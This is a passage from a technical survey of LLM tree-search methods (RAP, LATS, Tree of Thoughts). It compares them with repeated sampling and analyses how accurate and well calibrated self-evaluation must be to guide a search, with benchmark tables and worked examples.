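Without a reward, the tree search solved almost no problems. All six rates match whole numbers of problems out of 57, the number of four-move problems in the main experiment, so the test probably used those problems. On that set, chain of thought also solved 0.02, and at least one of ten sampled plans was correct in 0.07 of cases. Using a heuristic made a very large difference, but self-evaluation was the weakest of the three heuristics on its own. Adding it to the other two raised the rate by 0.03, or about two problems.

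In every row, the search also used an external program that listed only the moves Blocksworld's rules allow, so the model could not waste attempts on illegal ones.

Self-evaluation was more useful in maths. Hao and colleagues used the first 300 problems of GSM8K and always included state confidence, which measures how much repeated answers to a sub-question agree.

| Rewards used | 1 iteration | 10 iterations | 10 iterations, answers pooled |
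|---|---|---|---|
| State confidence | 35.0% | 44.7% | 49.0% |
| State confidence and action likelihood | 37.3% | 42.3% | 44.3% |
| State confidence and self-evaluation | 41.0% | 45.0% | 50.3% |

With one iteration, self-evaluation added 6 points. With ten, it added 0.3 points (one problem out of 300), or 1.3 points when RAP pooled its answers. RAP's design plausibly explains this pattern. Its simulations ignore state confidence, so without self-evaluation they have no rating to guide them, and the first path is presumably close to arbitrary. After ten iterations, RAP has tried enough paths to pick out a good one using state confidence. Hao and colleagues likewise describe self-evaluation as a guide to where to explore first that takes little compute.

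They attribute the difference between the two tasks to how hard it is to judge a step. In maths, a model may struggle to write a correct step but still notice an error in arithmetic or logic afterwards. In Blocksworld, judging whether a move is good requires thinking several moves ahead, which is as hard as planning. Action likelihood is more useful in Blocksworld than in maths. Blocksworld moves are short and follow a fixed format, so their probability mostly reflects which move the model favours. A maths step is a free-form sentence, so its probability also depends on irrelevant choices of wording.

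Repeated sampling accounts for much of RAP's gain on maths. In the main GSM8K experiment, a single chain of thought scored 29.4%, and the most common answer from ten chains scored 46.8%. RAP with ten iterations scored 48.6%, or 51.6% with pooled answers. Ten plain samples gave more than three quarters of the total improvement. They also used less compute than ten RAP iterations, because each iteration generates and rates several options at every step.

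The logic puzzles of PrOntoQA may be better evidence for self-evaluation, which is RAP's only reward there. RAP got 94.2% of final answers right, compared with 89.8% for the most common answer from 20 chains. Its proofs were fully correct in 78.8% of cases, compared with 64.8% for a single chain. But Hao and colleagues report no run without the reward, so RAP's step-by-step format could account for part of the gain.

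### LATS

The largest published effect is on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Zhou and colleagues ran LATS on 100 questions with GPT-3.5. The full system solved 63%, and the version without the model's score solved 37%.

In this test, the environment reveals whether an answer is right, and LATS had up to 50 attempts at each question. The 63% is therefore the share of questions that LATS answered correctly at least once. It is weak evidence of how often LATS would be right when no correct answer is supplied and it has to choose a single answer itself.

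Other methods had the same advantage, so the comparison with them is still informative. ReAct, an agent that alternates reasoning with actions but builds no tree, solved 32% in one attempt. Taking the best of several attempts raised this to 38%, and 250 attempts raised it only to 42%, so trying more often doesn't explain a result of 63%.

The model's score may contribute less than the full 26 points. Reflexion, an agent that retries after writing a reflection on its mistakes, solved 51% without any tree. LATS without the score did worse than Reflexion, although it presumably still wrote reflections. A badly guided tree may concentrate its attempts on poor branches, so part of the 26 points could be the harm done by a bad heuristic. The full system scored 12 points higher than Reflexion.

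The other ablations show that the parts of LATS depend on each other. Replacing Monte Carlo tree search with depth-first search, while keeping a pruning rule based on the model's judgement, reduced the result to 42%, a loss of 21 points. Removing the reflections reduced it to 58%, a loss of 5 points. Together with the 26 points lost by removing the score, these losses add up to 52 points, but the full system is only 31 points ahead of a single ReAct attempt. The score and the search algorithm each contribute much more when used together, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the gain.

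Small differences on this benchmark deserve little weight, because Zhou and colleagues' tables list both 39% and 49% for Tree of Thoughts under what appear to be the same settings.

Zhou and colleagues ran no such ablation on their other tasks, which also supply outside feedback. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, where LATS can run the model's tests, GPT-3.5 solved 68.1% of problems with Reflexion and 83.8% with LATS. GPT-4 solved 91.0% with Reflexion and 92.7% with LATS, a difference of about three problems. On WebShop, LATS satisfied 75.9% of the customers' requirements on average, against 59.1% for the best of 30 ReAct attempts. It made a fully successful purchase in 38% of the 50 tasks and ReAct in 32%, a difference of three tasks.

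### Repeated sampling on the same budget

Most of these comparisons count attempts or iterations, which can hide large differences in computation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) describes an earlier study by Wang and colleagues that gave seven methods, including Tree of Thoughts, the same cap of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens. Taking the most common answer from repeated chains of thought often beat the more elaborate methods. Mirzaei cautions that the study used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no error bars, so differences of less than about ten points could be noise.

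Mirzaei repeated the comparison with three models from the Qwen2.5 family (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) on two maths benchmarks, counting every token each method produced. No method reliably beat repeated sampling with the same number of tokens. Repeated sampling did better in all 18 comparisons in which a model inspected its own output, although many of the differences were small enough to be chance.

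One of Mirzaei's tests isolates the effect of self-evaluation, although none of his methods was a tree search. The model wrote eight answers and then picked the one it judged best. Mirzaei compared this pick with the most common answer among the same eight, so only the selection method differed. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the most common answer scored 8.0 points higher than the model's pick on one benchmark and 11.3 points higher on the other. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The trend in favour of self-evaluation might continue with larger models, but Mirzaei did not test any.

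The smallest model was also poor at determining when to retry. When Mirzaei ran Reflexion on it, the model rated its first answer correct on every question, so it never retried.

Counting works only when the correct answer is the most common one. This is often true on GSM8K but seldom on Game of 24, where GPT-4's chains rarely succeeded. An evaluator can help on Game of 24 because a correct equation is easy to recognise even when it is rare. Counting is also of little use for plans, essays and programs, because a model seldom writes the same one twice.

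Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, found the same contrast between tasks. They compared tree search with drawing 32 complete answers and choosing the highest-scoring one, using the same evaluator for both. On Game of 24, choosing from 32 answers reached 54.1% with about 2,500 tokens, while tree search averaged 84.3% with 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. On GSM8K, choosing from 32 answers reached 53.4% with about 3,500 tokens, while tree search averaged 56.0% with no more than 2,000 tokens.

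Scoring partial solutions can therefore work much better than scoring finished ones, at least in a puzzle where an early mistake makes a correct solution impossible. But the experiment used a value network trained on whether the model's earlier solutions were correct, rather than self-evaluation. It also used a 2023 base model, Llama2-7B. The result supports tree search with a trained heuristic, but leaves open whether self-evaluation without such training would work as well.

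The outcome can also depend on the budget and the model. Mahila and Maurya (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, tested two tree-search methods with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. One method merged states with similar meanings so aggressively that it ran out of states to explore, so a larger budget could not improve it. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) argues that deeper search with light feedback suits models tuned to follow instructions, while models whose samples vary widely need a strong external signal, such as a separately trained evaluator of steps.

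### Models that search in their own text

Reasoning models, which reason at length in text before they answer, give another reason to doubt these gains. They can propose a step, judge it and move to another in a single output, without a program to manage the tree. GPT-4's weakness in 2023 was that it committed itself within a few words, which reasoning models have much less need to do.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how this internal search works. The researchers had 27 models play four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board. They could read the full reasoning of 14 of the models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B but not GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. They used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 reasoning traces into trees of the moves considered, and checked a sample of these against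 trees made by people.

Models that searched more won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also built larger trees and won more games at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. The benefit came from breadth, the number of different first moves a model considered. Once the researchers accounted for breadth, looking further ahead did not predict a higher win rate. The models' deepest line of play averaged 1.8 moves, counting both players' moves, compared with four to six for human players in earlier research.

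The models also made little use of the lookahead that they did write. Chen and colleagues tried to predict each model's move from its tree with two calculations. One scored the positions at the ends of the branches and passed those scores back to the first move, assuming that each player would choose the best reply. The other was myopic and scored only the position immediately after each first move. The myopic calculation predicted the moves better for every model. When only one calculation predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic one on 1,236 turns and the other on 512.

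Both calculations scored positions with a formula from research on human players, based on patterns such as three pieces in a row. A model that evaluated deep positions by other criteria would therefore look more myopic than it was. An experiment on three of the models avoided this problem. The researchers deleted parts of a model's reasoning and had it choose again from what remained.

Deleting the conclusion and all discussion of the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well changed this rate by at most 2.1 points. The model therefore rarely needed to reread the deeper lookahead, but the lookahead may still have been useful, because the shallow paragraphs may sometimes have contained conclusions drawn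 from it.

Explicit tree search might help with this weakness, because backpropagation passes on the value of a deep state whether or not the model would have used it. Chen and colleagues did not test this or compare any of the models with Tree of Thoughts, RAP or LATS at equal computation, and they studied only one game. They suggest as one possible explanation that a model's predictions become less reliable the further ahead it looks, so ignoring them is sensible. If that is the reason, passing deep scores back up the tree could make the model's choices worse.

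## How accurate are self-assigned values, and how accurate must they be?

A tree search needs an estimate of how likely a plan is to succeed from its current state. Several designs instead have the model judge whether the latest step is correct, which is a different question. For example, restating the problem is correct but makes no progress, while a solver who mistakenly writes 100 − 72 = 38 may notice the error two lines later and still reach the right answer.

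### Correct so far, or likely to succeed?

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, propose scoring a partial solution by how much it helps. Let q(x, p) be the probability that a given model solves problem x when it continues from partial solution p, and let q(x, ∅) be the probability that it solves x from scratch. The gain from p is

g(x, p) = q(x, p) − q(x, ∅).

Suppose a model solves a problem in three of eight attempts from scratch, and in six of eight after reading the first half of another solution. The gain from reading it is 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375. A negative gain means the model would do better without the partial solution.

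To measure gains, Zhou and colleagues had seven open models write 20,000 solutions to maths problems, then cut the solutions off at points between 10% and 90% of their length. Six small models, averaging about 2 billion parameters, tried to finish each partial solution eight times. This method didn't require anyone to label steps as correct or incorrect.

The gain rose as the models saw more of an original solution that ended in the right answer. If the original ended in a wrong answer, the gain stayed near zero at first and fell sharply later, so the openings of failed solutions did little harm on average. Some of these openings may not have contained the error yet, and others may have contained one the small models could recover from.

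Zhou and colleagues used these measurements to train an evaluator on 280,000 comparisons between partial solutions. They compared it in beam search with evaluators that had the same architecture but different training targets. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the MATH500 benchmark, with Llama-3.1-8B as the proposer.

| Training target | 4 candidates per stage | 8 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
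| Correctness of each step | 43.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 23.0 |
| Value of the partial solution | 42.8 | 45.0 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Steps linked to the final outcome | 50.2 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 65.6 |
| Gain | 57.4 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 73.6 |

The evaluator trained on step correctness was the only one that did worse with 100 candidates than with four. On one easy counting problem, it chose a 478-token solution that reached the answer, repeated it and kept going, while the evaluator trained on gain chose a 195-token solution.

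The definition of gain probably doesn't explain its lead over value. The training comparisons are always between partial solutions to the same problem, so q(x, ∅) cancels out:

g(x, p₁) − g(x, p₂) = q(x, p₁) − q(x, p₂).

For any one solver, ranking by gain is the same as ranking by value, so the advantage more likely comes from other parts of the training, such as averaging over six solvers or comparing partial solutions from different attempts at the same problem. The contrast with step correctness is also imperfect, because the dataset that supplied the step labels infers them from the outcomes of attempted completions.

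The best scores also depended on the proposer. The evaluator worked better for Llama-3.1-8B when Zhou and colleagues gave more weight to the weaker of the six models, and better for Qwen2.5-32B when they gave more weight to the stronger ones. This is expected if a state's value depends on which model has to finish the plan.

All these evaluators had special training, so the experiment shows which quantity is worth estimating, but not how well a model without that training estimates it when judging its own work.

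### How often does the better candidate score higher?

Discrimination accuracy measures how often an evaluator scores a correct candidate above an incorrect one for the same problem. Guessing gives 50%. Only the order of the scores counts, so an evaluator can have perfect discrimination accuracy even if its scores are badly calibrated.

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured discrimination accuracy on programs written by CodeLlama-13B, an open model for code. Two of the datasets, Spider and Bird, require translating a question into an SQL database query. In the third, GSM8K, the model answers each maths problem by writing a short Python program. The evaluator's prompt contains the problem, a program and an instruction to judge whether the program is correct, and the score is the probability that the model answers "Yes".

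| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B with execution results | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with execution results | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

Only the CodeLlama-13B rows are for self-evaluation. Without help, the model did no better than a coin toss on Bird and not much better on Spider. GPT-4-Turbo was much more accurate, especially in maths, where it gave its highest score to a correct program on 59.8% of the problems. That is close to the maximum of about 64%, the share of problems with a correct program among the candidates.

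The last two rows show the effect of running the programs. Chen and colleagues looked at 50 pairs from Bird that CodeLlama-13B had ranked in the wrong order. In 25 of them, it had preferred a query that would not run. They therefore gave every program that failed to run a score of zero, which raised CodeLlama-13B's accuracy on Bird from 49.4% to 78.8%. Adding the program's output to the prompt raised it only to 79.6%. Most of the improvement on SQL thus came from checking whether the program ran, which the model did not have to judge. In maths, the check added only 2.3 points, and the output another 6.1.

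### How accurate does tree search need its evaluator to be?

To find out how accurate an evaluator the search needs, Chen and colleagues built a simulated one whose accuracy they could set. It takes an oracle score s, found by comparing a program's result with the known answer, and returns s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise.

In maths, s is either 1 or 0. With τ = 0.9, the correct program in a pair scores higher if neither score is inverted, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. The two scores tie in 18% of pairs and are in the wrong order in 1%. If a coin toss settles the ties, discrimination accuracy is 90%, the same as τ.

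They used this evaluator with three methods, and CodeLlama-13B was the proposer in all of them. Re-ranking samples five complete programs and returns the one with the highest score. Iterative correction revises a program for up to ten rounds. Tree search uses a version of Monte Carlo tree search to build a program one line of Python or one clause of SQL at a time.

At settings of 0.8 or below, tree search did worse than both other methods on all three datasets. Its results rose sharply at 0.9, where it began to outperform them. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. With CodeLlama-13B as the evaluator, it took an average of 296 seconds per question on Bird, compared with 17 seconds for re-ranking.

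Tree search was slow mainly because it expanded each partial program into complete programs for the evaluator to score. In a preliminary study, Chen and colleagues tried having models score the partial programs directly, but the models struggled. The discrimination accuracies in the table above are also for complete programs, so accuracy may well be lower on partial plans, which Tree of Thoughts has to score.

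The next table shows the percentage of problems solved with real evaluators, and with a simulated one that never inverts its scores.

| Evaluator | Method | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One program | 62.3 | 16.0 | 39.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B | Re-ranking | 57.5 | 13.3 | 39.7 |
| CodeLlama-13B | Tree search | 55.5 | 13.3 | 41.0 |
| CodeLlama-13B with execution results | Re-ranking | 65.5 | 21.0 | 42.8 |
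| CodeLlama-13B with execution results | Tree search | 62.5 | 22.7 | 46.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with execution results | Re-ranking | 67.0 | 22.3 | 47.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with execution results | Tree search | 66.0 | 22.7 | 51.0 |
| Oracle scores | Re-ranking | 71.0 | 27.0 | 64.1 |
| Oracle scores | Tree search | 76.2 | 29.3 | 73.0 |

On both SQL datasets, planning with unaided self-evaluation did worse than generating a single program. Adding execution results to the evaluation reversed this, but tree search still had no reliable advantage over re-ranking. Its only statistically significant advantage was on Spider with oracle scores. Tree search's GSM8K figures are higher, but they cover only 100 of the 500 problems, and a test on those same 100 found no significant difference.

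Chen and colleagues also examined problems that re-ranking solved and tree search did not, using the strongest evaluator they had tested end to end on each dataset. In 35 of the 61 cases, the evaluator scored a wrong program above a correct one. Once a wrong partial program had a high score, the search tended to commit to it. In the other 26 cases, the search stopped before it found a correct program.

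Iterative correction also failed in maths, where CodeLlama-13B often ignored the instruction to fix the program and instead copied it out with an explanation in English. The explanation shared words with the problem, which raised the evaluator's score, but the result was no longer a working program. Only 10.2% of answers were correct, but the executability check brought this back up to 42.2%.

#### When every score is the same

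Even correct scores can fail to guide a search if they are all equal. On Bird, with oracle scores, iterative correction solved 25 problems that tree search missed. In 12 of them, tree search picked a wrong partial program from several with the same score. Such ties can occur early in the search, when none of the completions is correct yet and every step scores 0.

Two states would rarely tie exactly if each were scored by a language model's probability of "Yes". Ties are more likely in Tree of Thoughts, because its three verdicts can produce only ten different totals. When many states tie, the search has to choose between them by some rule unrelated to their quality, such as the order in which the proposer listed them.

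#### How general is the 90% threshold?

The 90% figure comes from one proposer and tasks in which that proposer could often write a correct program in one attempt. By contrast, GPT-4 almost never solved Game of 24 in a single attempt, so tree search can improve results much more there, and a less accurate evaluator may be good enough. That would help explain why replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 as the evaluator reduced performance so little.

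The simulated errors also occur at random, whereas a real evaluator may make the same mistake about every program of a certain kind. A real evaluator with 90% accuracy could therefore do worse than the simulated one if it misjudges the programs that the proposer writes most often.

### Longer plans need more accurate scores

Suppose a search keeps a single branch at each step, and the right branch survives each choice with probability 0.9. It survives three steps with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and ten steps with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A 90% chance of surviving ten steps would require a probability of about 99% at each step. An evaluator that is accurate enough for Game of 24, which takes three steps, may therefore not be accurate enough for a ten-step crossword.

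This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. In practice, an evaluator that misunderstands a problem at the first step will probably misunderstand it at the second. In the extreme case, it might judge every step correctly on 90% of problems and fail on the other 10%. The right branch would then survive ten steps on 90% of problems instead of 35%. But a second search would fail on the same problems as the first.

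Keeping more branches helps a great deal. Imagine ten candidates at each step, only one of which can lead to a solution, and an evaluator that scores the right one above each wrong one with probability 0.9. If the search keeps only the top candidate, the right one has to beat all nine others, which happens with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%. (A discrimination accuracy of 90% is therefore not the same as a 90% chance of survival.)

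| Candidates kept | Right one survives one step | Right one survives ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 0.008% |
| 3 | 95% | 58% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99% |

These figures again assume that the steps are independent, and now also that the nine comparisons are. Treating the comparisons as independent is optimistic, because a single low score for the right candidate would make it lose to many rivals at once. Even if the right candidate survives, the search still has to pick the right plan from those it has kept.

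Backtracking helps if a reliable goal test detects failed attempts and the evaluator doesn't repeat its mistakes. If each attempt independently has a 35% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58% with two attempts and 88% with five. Evaluation errors also matter less in problems with several correct routes, because the search can discard one and still reach a solution by another.

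### Can models check their own finished answers?

Two influential studies found that GPT-4 and other models from 2023 were often bad at judging finished answers. Judging a partial plan should be harder, because it also requires predicting how the rest of the plan will go.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. Earlier work had reported large improvements from this procedure, but it had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues reproduced the improvements, then ran the procedure without the correct answers.

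On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 started at 75.9%. Two rounds of review with the known answers raised it to 84.3%, while two rounds without them lowered it to 74.7%. GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 97.5% with the answers and to 89.0% without them. GPT-3.5 dropped most on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 75.8% to 41.8%. None of the reworded review prompts tested on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 improved accuracy.

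Huang and colleagues conclude that the models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". But their experiment tests more than judgement, because the model also has to write a new answer. A prompt to look for serious problems may also lead a model to change a right answer. In a tree search, wrongly judging a state to be flawed only lowers its score, and the state may still rank above the alternatives.

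Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, studied judgement separately from rewriting. They tested GPT-4 on Game of 24, on colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, on Blocksworld, and on Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but describes them in unrelated words. In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 proposed an answer, judged it, and tried again if it found fault, for up to 15 rounds. Other versions replaced GPT-4 as the judge with a sound checker, a program that never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

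| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Sound checker with feedback | Sound checker, 15 fresh guesses | Right answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

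Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct answer, so the loop discarded correct colourings and ended with worse ones. The sound checker raised the success rate on every task, even when GPT-4 received no feedback and just guessed again. Most of the improvement therefore came from reliably recognising correct answers rather than from explaining what was wrong with the others.

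The graph-colouring result also shows how misleading plain accuracy can be. GPT-4's verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, but 382 of the 500 colourings in that test were wrong, so an evaluator that rejected everything would have been right 76.4% of the time.

In Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 Game of 24 problems with tree search, but self-critique solved only 3% of the same problems when Stechly and colleagues tested it. Part of the gap must come from the proposer, since even with a sound checker, proposing whole equations solved only 38%. Tree of Thoughts makes the problem easier by splitting it into single operations. A model's poor record at judging complete answers therefore doesn't settle how useful its judgements are inside a search.

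### Is checking easier than solving?

Much of the early optimism about self-evaluation rested on the idea that checking a solution takes less work than finding one. For many problems, this is true of algorithms. To check a graph colouring, for example, a program only has to look at each connection once and compare the two colours, whereas no known algorithm finds colourings efficiently for all large graphs.

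Stechly and colleagues reply that such facts may be irrelevant to language models, because a problem's difficulty for an algorithm matters only if the model runs something like that algorithm. They suspect that models do something closer to retrieving similar text. GPT-4's performance on colourings, which a program can easily check, supports at least the first part of this argument.

Tree search also needs to evaluate partial solutions, and the argument applies only to finished ones. It is therefore a reason to expect a good goal test, but not a good heuristic. Deciding whether a partly coloured graph can still be completed is itself a colouring problem, and can be as hard as the original. RAP's weak results from self-evaluation in Blocksworld are consistent with this.

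#### Newer models

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a much wider range of models and tasks. They used nine benchmarks and 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, including the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each verifier reasoned in writing before it accepted or rejected a finished answer.

Verifier gain measures a verifier's usefulness as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. It estimates how much a system would improve if it kept sampling answers until the verifier accepted one. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and, as a verifier, accepts 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 78.5% of the time, but the gain is only 9 points, because 79% of the accepted answers are correct, or (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95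 + 0.3 × 0.6).

Self-verification gave smaller gains than verification by another model. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking themselves, and for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 the gain from doing so was close to zero. Training for reasoning made the Qwen models better at solving problems but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

A likely reason is that these models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The remaining errors are then those the model failed to catch the first time. A model can therefore have good judgement overall and still gain little from self-verification, but a second check by the same model still gives a search little new information.

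Verification worked best on maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles. It worked less well on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, and on matrix multiplication, which has no shortcut for checking answers. So checking does seem to be easier than solving for language models on some tasks, although self-verification added little on any of them.

The strongest evidence for self-checking comes from planning. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, used a loop much like the one that had failed for GPT-4. It raised the success rate of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, from 49.8% to 89.3% on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5%. On a harder task, delivering packages between cities, Gemini improved from 18.9% to 32.8%.

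The main difference seems to be the prompt, which lists the rules for every action. The model then checks the plan against those rules one action at a time, writing down the resulting state after each, rather than judging the whole plan at once. Taking the majority of five such critiques brought Gemini's Blocksworld results close to those with a perfect checker. Better models probably also helped, since the smaller Gemma-2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld at all.

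Other work also suggests that the pessimism of 2023 went too far. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning and found that a range of open models, including models without special training for long reasoning, often corrected the errors as they continued (*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*). *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models become much better at checking their own solutions when trained to do so.

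In tree search, the step-by-step check that worked for Gemini can establish that every move in a partial plan is legal and what state the blocks are in, but not that the goal is within reach, which is the information the search needs. None of these newer studies of self-checking measured how well a model predicts its own success from a partial plan, and none tested a frontier model from 2026.

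## What does miscalibration do to the search?

Calibration is the agreement between an evaluator's scores and actual success rates. If an evaluator is well calibrated, about 70% of the states it scores at 0.7 go on to succeed. Poor calibration can make a search waste effort or drop good states, even if the evaluator ranks every state correctly.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by score, often ten of them, and compares each bin's average score with the share of its cases that succeeded. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

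ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |average score in b − success rate in b|.

Suppose two evaluators score four groups of states, all the same size:

| Group | States that succeed | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Evaluator A ranks the groups perfectly, but its scores are too high by 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25, so its ECE is 0.475. Evaluator B gives every state the overall success rate of 0.40. All its predictions fall into one bin, where the average score equals the success rate, so its ECE is 0. Yet a search guided by A would always prefer the better group, while one guided by B could only choose at random.

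Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn in *Know What You Don't Know* that measures based on bins can reward an evaluator for collapsing to a constant in this way. The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between each score and its outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). It also favours B, at 0.24 against 0.44 (lower is better). A low calibration error is therefore no evidence that an evaluator can guide a search.

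Many studies also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC resembles discrimination accuracy, but it usually compares cases from different problems as well as cases from the same problem.

### Which searches depend on the size of the scores?

The table shows how two simple distortions affect different ways of using the scores.

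| Use of the scores | Add 0.2 to every score | Halve every score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the b best | No change | No change |
| Prune below a fixed threshold | Prunes less | Prunes more |
| Random draw weighted by exp(score/τ) | No change | Same as doubling τ |
| Random draw weighted by a power of the score | Evens out the odds | No change |
| UCT with self-assigned values only | No change | Same as doubling w |
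| UCT with self-assigned values and real rewards | Favours states with few visits | Penalises states with few visits |

A strictly increasing change to the final scores doesn't affect which b states the search keeps, but such a change to the evaluator's scores can if the program combines them with something else before ranking. In the earlier example from self-evaluation guided beam search, a step with a proposer probability of 0.3 and an evaluator score of 0.9 narrowly beat a step with 0.6 and 0.4. If an overconfident evaluator gives the steps 0.95 and 0.85 instead, the first still has the higher evaluator score, but the combined scores become 0.53 and 0.71, so the second ranks higher.

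#### Thresholds and budgets

A threshold is hard to set when the scores bunch together. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) had the model Qwen3-4B look up documents only when its confidence in an answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25.0% to 30.6%, because few confidence scores fell between those values. After extra training that improved the model's calibration, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. If a tree search pruned states using scores bunched like those before the extra training, most thresholds would prune almost the same states.

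Some programs also use the score to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for at least one success with probability C is

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

If each attempt from a state has a 10% chance of success, the program needs 44 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success. If the evaluator scores that state at 0.9, the program makes only two attempts, and the real chance of success is 19%. Park and colleagues observed this failure with a trained evaluator. Its uncorrected scores led the program to make about one of 64 possible attempts per problem. Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.8% of the MATH500 problems this way, compared with 47.6% when the program used all 64 attempts.

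Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, use self-assigned values in both ways. Their agent answers questions by searching documents, and stops to write an answer once a state's value reaches a threshold, so overrating a state can end the research too early. Until then, it picks the next state to expand at random, with probability proportional to

V^(1/r),

where r is the share of the budget that remains. The exponent grows as the budget runs out, which should concentrate effort on the best states. With two states valued at 0.9 and 0.3, the better one has a 75% chance of selection at the start and a 99% chance when a quarter of the budget remains. If the model reports 0.90 and 0.85 instead, those chances are 51% and 56%, so the search hardly concentrates at all.

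An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how much the scale matters. With the model GPT-OSS-20B, tree search got an average of 21.5% of answers exactly right when it picked states at random, 30.9% when it used the model's values without the changing exponent, and 38.8% with the exponent. The exponent added the last gain by making the search favor high-scoring states more strongly as the budget ran down, using the same kind of score. The system's critic rates the progress made by the latest step, which is meant to counter overconfidence, but Li and colleagues did not measure its calibration.

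#### UCT

UCT adds a bonus for rarely visited states to each state's average value. Adding the same amount to every sibling's value has no effect on the choice between them. Shrinking the gaps does have an effect, because the bonus stays the same size. If the model reports a + kV instead of the true value V, each state's total is

a + kV + w·sqrt(ln N(parent) / N(s)) = a + k·(V + (w/k)·sqrt(ln N(parent) / N(s))).

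The search therefore behaves as if the exploration weight were w/k.

Suppose two siblings have true values of 0.9 and 0.3, and the search divides 50 visits between them with an exploration weight w of 1. If every visit returns the true value, the weaker sibling gets 5 visits. If the model instead scores them 0.90 and 0.85, the gap is a twelfth of its true size, so the search behaves as if w were 12 and the weaker sibling gets 22 visits.

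The better sibling still gets most of the visits, and its share grows if the search continues. After 5,000 visits, the weaker sibling would have about 930 with the compressed scores and 21 with the true ones. But language-model agents seldom search for that long. RAP ran 10 or 20 iterations in its first Blocksworld tests, and LATS made at most 50 attempts at each HotPotQA question.

Exaggerated gaps cause the opposite problem. Suppose two siblings have true values of 0.6 and 0.4, and the model scores them 0.95 and 0.10. The weaker sibling gets 3 visits out of 50 instead of 14. That saves effort if the model ranks the siblings correctly, but if it ranks them in the wrong order, the better one gets only 3 visits.

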